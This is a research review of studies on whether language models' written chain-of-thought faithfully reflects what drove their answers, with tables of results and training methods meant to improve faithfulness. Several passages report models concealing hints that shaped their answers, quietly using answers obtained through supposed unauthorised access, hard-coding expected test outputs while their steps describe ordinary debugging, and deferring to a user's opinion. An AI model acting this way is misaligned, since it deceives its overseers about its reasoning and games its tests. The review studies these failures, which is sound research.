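Planted cues can show that a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked pairs of opposite questions that a model can't both answer "no" without contradicting itself, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

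Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each chain of thought looks plausible alone. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

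The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors went in the same direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
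| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% (2 pairs) |

The other chains were not necessarily faithful, because a model that used the same unmentioned shortcut for both questions could answer consistently and pass. The rates also depend on how carefully the researchers removed ambiguous questions. Earlier versions of the dataset gave rates of 3.2 to 19.6%.

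A model might also contradict itself because different wording leads it to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Its written reasoning could then still reflect how it reached each answer. For the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but switched arguments, which differences in recall can't explain.

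The researchers also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, had to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried a single combination for $n = 2$, then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ above 1. The answer was right, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the model recognised the step as invalid, but this doesn't show that it represented the step as invalid when it wrote it.

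*Would this change your answer?* (2026) extends the search with counterfactual experiments on Qwen3-8B. It finds many more cases without planted cues, including some where the steps contain nothing false but omit an important part of the decision.

### Reading the answer before the steps

If a model has settled on its answer in advance, its activations might reveal this before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a signal in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no:

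$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, activations that point more in the direction of $w$ predict a yes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where an AUC of 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | AUC before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
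| Judging sentences about sport | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

Prediction was weakest on logical deduction for all five models, which suggests that they worked out more of the answer while writing. 

Written steps can still be useful when a probe can predict the answer early. On anachronisms, writing steps raised Qwen's accuracy by 12 points even though the probe predicted its final answer perfectly. A model may also form a correct first estimate and then write steps that actually confirm it.

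To test whether the signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added $w$ to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible. When steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the steps stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. The researchers steered every token, including the answer, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from the model committing to an answer early. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

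Their results also show that a model's reliance on its chain depends on how the chain is edited. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On anachronisms, the models did not need their steps, but replacing them with a misleading chain still changed more than half of the answers in every model.

### Why the task matters

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from models' chains. They call the share of removals that change the answer step necessity, and it varies widely between tasks, even for a single model:

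| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | GSM8K | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

One reason is redundancy. If a film review calls the film slow, dull and badly acted, a model can still call the review negative even if any one of these clues is removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with artificial reviews. Necessity was 3% for Claude and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 when a review had a single clue, and rose to 35% and 28% when it had conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

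Later steps can also make earlier ones unnecessary. In the oranges problem, deleting "6 apples cost $18" doesn't change the answer if the next line says that $12 remains for two oranges. In an extreme case, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on GSM8K was 2% without steps and 96% with them, yet removing a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest necessity scores. They say that a model with $k$ independent routes to an answer has a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to reduce necessity to zero, since removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

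High necessity scores can also mislead. Nemotron-Ultra answered only 26% of the medical questions correctly, so its answers may have been liable to change after any edit. The software that extracts answers can matter even more, since correcting it cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5% on a task of sorting news by topic. The paper also reports 91% necessity on GSM8K for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which is hard to reconcile with Zhai and colleagues' finding that the 7-billion version could lose about the last two thirds of its steps.

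## Does reasoning training make the written steps more faithful?

Reasoning training can make a model's written steps more faithful, but rewarding correct answers seems only partly effective. When a hint changes the answer, reasoning models mention the hint more often than comparable non-reasoning models, but many of their chains of thought still omit it. How much a model's answer relies on its steps seems to depend mostly on how well the model can do the task. Training models directly to disclose hints has worked better, though mainly on hints similar to those in the training data.

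### Hints that the steps leave out

In April 2025, Anthropic announced *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study by Chen, Benton and colleagues of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or metadata containing an answer. Some hints were right and some were wrong. A more troubling kind told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it an answer and left it to decide whether to use it. The table shows how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that the model had used:

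| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 25% | 39% |
| Troubling types, such as unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Both models had already gone through reasoning training, so these rates can't show what that training changed. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts more directly. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it found that R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were substantially more faithful than their counterparts. The comparison used only MMLU questions and only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. The paired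 models can also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap may not come from learning to reason.

### Where more reinforcement learning stops helping

Anthropic expected reinforcement learning on hard problems to make a model disclose more of what influenced it, because a model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem might also write those influences there. To test this, the researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and programming problems, rewarding correct results.

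Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training. If those relative gains cover the whole rise, disclosure started at about 17% and 14%, so RL added roughly 11 and 6 percentage points.

The way RL rewards models probably explains this limit. RL strengthens steps that help the model calculate the answer because they make a reward more likely. A sentence such as "I chose this because of the metadata" comes after the useful work and does not increase the reward.

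Disclosure was far lower when the researchers gave Claude hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. Claude learned to choose them on more than 99% of questions, but in more than half of the test settings its chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model has to choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint.

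In this experiment the model could collect the reward without solving the problems, so it had little need for a chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges that even the ordinary test questions were too easy to require written reasoning. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it might find it harder to omit from them something that influenced its answer.

### Twelve open-weight models

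Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each of 498 questions appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option. Young then measured disclosure in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models:

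| Model | Active parameters | Training, as listed | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | RL | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | RL | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | RL and SFT | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 11 billion | RL | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | RL | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 billion | RL | 73.1% | 91.2% |
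| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | RL | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 3 billion | RL and SFT | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | RL and SFT | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | RL and SFT | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | RL | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | RL | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token) explained only 7% of the variation in disclosure. Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does.

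The table gives little support to the claim about training method. With Claude as the judge, the eight models listed under RL alone have both the lowest score, 39.7%, and the highest, 89.9%. They average 70%, compared with 65% for the four models listed under both RL and SFT. The labels are also crude, since R1 is listed under RL alone although DeepSeek also put it through two rounds of SFT. Only three of the nine model families have more than one model in the test, so a family effect is hard to separate from differences between individual models.

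The ranking also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh under one method and first under the other, although Young describes the ranking as stable. The larger OLMo model scores 24 points higher than the smaller one with Claude as the judge, but 8 points lower with the panel. The results show that reasoning models differ widely in disclosure, but controlled training experiments would be needed to explain why.

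R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The wording of the hint clearly matters. Across the 12 models, disclosure was lowest, at 35.5%, for the hint that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorisation. The last hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have made the models more likely to mention it.

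A reader who sees only the final response learns much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a final response to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so the hint may be missing only because the question didn't call for an explanation.

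### Reliance when every step has a known answer

Reliance needs a different experiment. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which four boxes hold the letters A to D and the model has to track a series of swaps. It writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's own chain with a wrong one and let the model continue. For example, suppose the boxes start as A B C D:

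| Swap | Correct arrangement | Arrangement after an edit at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A D B (inserted) |
| Boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C D A B |
| Boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | B D A C |

If the model relies on the edited line, it will answer B D A C. An answer of D C A B means that it repaired the error or ignored the edit.

The task suits this test because models can't do it well without written steps. Four letters have 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds about 4.2% of the time. On problems with four or more swaps, every model that could do the task with written steps scored at or below that level without them.

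Xin tested 25 open-weight models, including Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the answer followed the edited step 16% of the time before post-training and 18% after. In the model with 14 billion, it did so 97% of the time before and 100% after.

Part of this rise is simply greater skill, since a model that can't carry out swaps can't carry an error forward either. Xin therefore also counted only the problems on which the model's own chain had been correct up to the point of the edit:

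| Parameters | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| 4 billion | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8 billion | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 97.3% | 99.6% |

In models with 4 billion parameters or more, post-training changed reliance by less than 3 points. The large gap in reliance at 1.7 billion parameters coincides with a gap in skill. The base model got its steps right up to the edit on 53% of problems, compared with 93% for the post-trained model. Across all 25 models, reliance and step accuracy correlated at 0.99.

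These results provide little evidence about native reasoning, because Xin ran the post-trained Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off. Both the base and post-trained models were prompted to reason, with three worked examples setting the format of their steps. The larger base models already followed the edit at least 93% of the time, so training could not raise reliance much.

A model might behave quite differently with thinking on. The line above the edit still contains the right arrangement, so the model could find the error by redoing one swap, although Xin argues that it could recover only by redoing every earlier swap. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models often make such repairs. Larger models might also need the steps less. On problems with only two swaps, accuracy without steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. OpenAI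 also found that unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text.

### Why high reliance can go with low disclosure

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning steps that never mention it. A model can therefore rely heavily on hints while rarely mentioning them.

Suppose a hint changes 100 answers. Of these, 90 depend on the written steps, and 25 have steps that mention the hint. That leaves 75 answers whose steps don't mention the hint. At most 10 of those don't depend on their steps, so at least 65 depend on steps that leave out the hint, even though it changed the answer.

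In the box-swap task, the steps record everything that matters and the prompt contains no hint to reveal, so a score of 100% does not show how often a model would disclose hints on Anthropic's questions.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) similarly distinguishes necessary chains from complete ones. A chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if, once the chain is known, the prompt doesn't help predict the answer any better. A chain can be necessary but incomplete, for instance when a hint affects the answer both through the steps and directly. Even a complete chain may not mention a hint. If the steps end with "so the answer is C", the chain may be enough to predict the answer, but a reader still can't tell why the model favoured C.

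Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't guarantee that it relies on its written steps or that those steps disclose what influenced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes extra rewards for steps that influence the answer and that a reader can check.

### Early results from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on examples without written steps can make its answers rely less on the steps it writes. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense or mathematics questions. The medical and commonsense examples contained only answers, while the GSM8K mathematics examples included solutions. The researchers then prompted each model to write out its steps, and cut those steps short, reworded them or replaced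 part of them with filler.

Fine-tuning Llama on commonsense questions or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, generally made it more likely to give the same answer after its steps were cut or replaced. The GPT models changed much less. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task.

One of their examples suggests another reason for Llama's result. Asked about a man with a painful eye, the original model discussed his contact lenses, his job and how the eye looked. The fine-tuned model wrote almost the same sentence about pain and blurry vision in step after step. In cases like this, the model relies less on its written steps because they contain less useful content. Cutting such a chain short removes no information, so the answer is unlikely to change.

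The original chain was also flawed, because its steps pointed to herpes simplex, which was one of the options, but the model chose herpes zoster. A model can therefore write informative steps and still give an answer that doesn't follow from them.

Early attempts to train for faithfulness could reduce accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made chains of thought more faithful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but cut accuracy by about 20%. On algebra and logic questions, some ways of choosing training examples made GPT-3.5's reasoning more faithful, but with the same approach Llama-3-8B did worse than a simple baseline.

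### Rewarding steps that predict behaviour

If the steps reveal what moved the answer, a reader should be able to predict how the model would have answered without it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a training method:

1. Ask the model a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it.
2. Show a second model the question with the cue, the steps and the answer. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
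3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its steps until the second model predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts.
4. Train the first model towards the steps that allowed a correct prediction and away from those that didn't.

For a question $x$, let $r^+$ and $y^+$ be successful steps and their answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ unsuccessful ones. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss is

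$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $R$ gives more or less weight to an example according to how much the steps helped or misled the second model. The loss doesn't penalise following a cue. It penalises steps that hide the cue's influence, and also steps that claim an influence the cue didn't have.

The main measure combines the share of cue-driven answers that the second model flags with the share of unaffected answers that it doesn't flag. It is the square root of their product, so a model that flags nothing scores zero. If the model flags 80% of the cue-driven answers and 10% of the others, the score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 85\%$.

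Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader caught 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training also worked much better than prompting. Hase and Potts asked Qwen3-235B for exhaustive or faithful reasoning, and even described the test to it, but the trained version scored 25 points higher than the original did with the best of these prompts.

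In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion, argued that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it gave reasons for answering yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The new steps let a reader predict how the model would answer if the person hadn't given an opinion. They don't prove that the model reached one verdict and then changed it, because the training rewards a correct prediction and can't check whether that change happened.

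The benefit extended to some unfamiliar cases. On cues not in the training data, the version trained with rewritten steps scored 81%, while a version trained by RL alone levelled off at about 67%. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model trained only on MMLU, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including one of medical questions.

Training helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment that marks it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, the score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts also trained models to write steps that would help a reader predict answers to related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. This improved predictions by only about 2 points, and they saw no transfer between this training and training on cues.

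The method usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts did not include a reward for correct answers, and they expect that adding one would make the drop smaller.

### Sending the answer through the steps

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change which parts of the text can update the model's weights. In ordinary RL, an update can strengthen a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. They tried four ways of discouraging this:

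- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from using information directly from the prompt while the software calculates an update.
- The gradient mask keeps that connection in the calculation but prevents it from contributing to the update.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain of thought change the weights directly.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

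CoT Gradient was the most consistent. For one layer with input $X$, weights $W$ and bias $b$, it calculates

$$Y = (X \odot m)W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at positions in the chain of thought and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\text{sg}$ keeps the weights' values but treats them as constants when computing the update. The layer's output is therefore unchanged, but only positions in the chain of thought contribute to the update of $W$.

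In the first experiment, Gemma-3-1B was trained on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to follow the guess, which is enough for about 75% accuracy, but its written steps seldom included the guess. All four methods made the guess appear in the steps more often. CoT Gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the guess as well as making that reliance more visible.

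Jia and colleagues then changed the guess in either the prompt or the written steps and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities. As ordinary RL went on, the answer became more sensitive to changes in the prompt relative to changes in the steps. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the steps mattered at least about as much as the prompt. This is direct evidence that rewarding right answers can make a model rely less on its written steps when a shortcut is available.

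In the second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. The models learned to store the expected outputs in a table. The 4-billion-parameter models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary RL, the written steps described general debugging and almost never showed the table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the steps much more often, while the gradient mask didn't, and none of the methods stopped the cheating.

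A third experiment tested whether the effect carried over to hints that were absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints, then added wrong ones at test time. CoT Gradient was as accurate as ordinary RL on questions without hints, and the two versions followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary RL, the written steps became less likely to include a hint that the model followed. With CoT Gradient, they still included it in about 90% of such cases.

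That last figure probably overstates disclosure, because the looser of the two measures seems to count any chain that contains the hinted value. A model that adopts a wrong hint as its answer can include the value in its steps just by stating its result. The stricter measure, which counts only explicit acknowledgements, stayed stable with CoT Gradient and declined with ordinary RL. The hints were new but the subject was still mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

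### Training each step to follow from its support

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) reports the smallest gains and examines how the steps depend on each other. A language model marks which earlier steps each new step needs. In the oranges problem, "12 ÷ 2 = 6" needs the line with the remaining $12 but not the line with the price of an apple. The paper measures unfaithfulness as the share of the tested model's dependence on earlier steps that comes from unmarked steps.

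As in STaR, they sample solutions from the model and keep the ones with correct answers. They then fine-tune the model to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta^{F}(\tau \mid q) + \alpha \log p_\theta^{H}(\tau \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $\tau$ the complete solution. In the first term the model predicts each step from everything before it. In the second it sees only the question and the supporting steps. Suppose the model gives "12 ÷ 2 = 6" a probability of 0.9 with the full text and 0.5 with only its support. The second term pushes the 0.5 up, so the line comes to depend less on unrelated text.

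These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where lower unfaithfulness is better:

| Version | Unfaithfulness, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithfulness, Omni-MATH-2 | Accuracy, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.3% | 75.7% | 22.1% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 35.9% |
| Faithfulness-aware fine-tuning | 19.7% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| The same, with unneeded steps removed | 18.3% | 78.8% | 20.9% | 35.9% |

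Faithfulness-aware training didn't reduce accuracy, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.1 points on MATH and 0.3 on Omni-MATH-2, with standard errors of about 0.6 to 0.7 on each score. Liu and colleagues call the improvement relatively modest. Removing steps that didn't lead to the answer helped more, though unfaithfulness on MATH still ended higher than it started.

Both tests are in mathematics, so they don't show whether the results transfer to other subjects. The objective also isn't designed to make the model reveal hints. The model sees the question in both of its terms, so if the question contains a professor's opinion, the model can use that opinion at every step without mentioning it.
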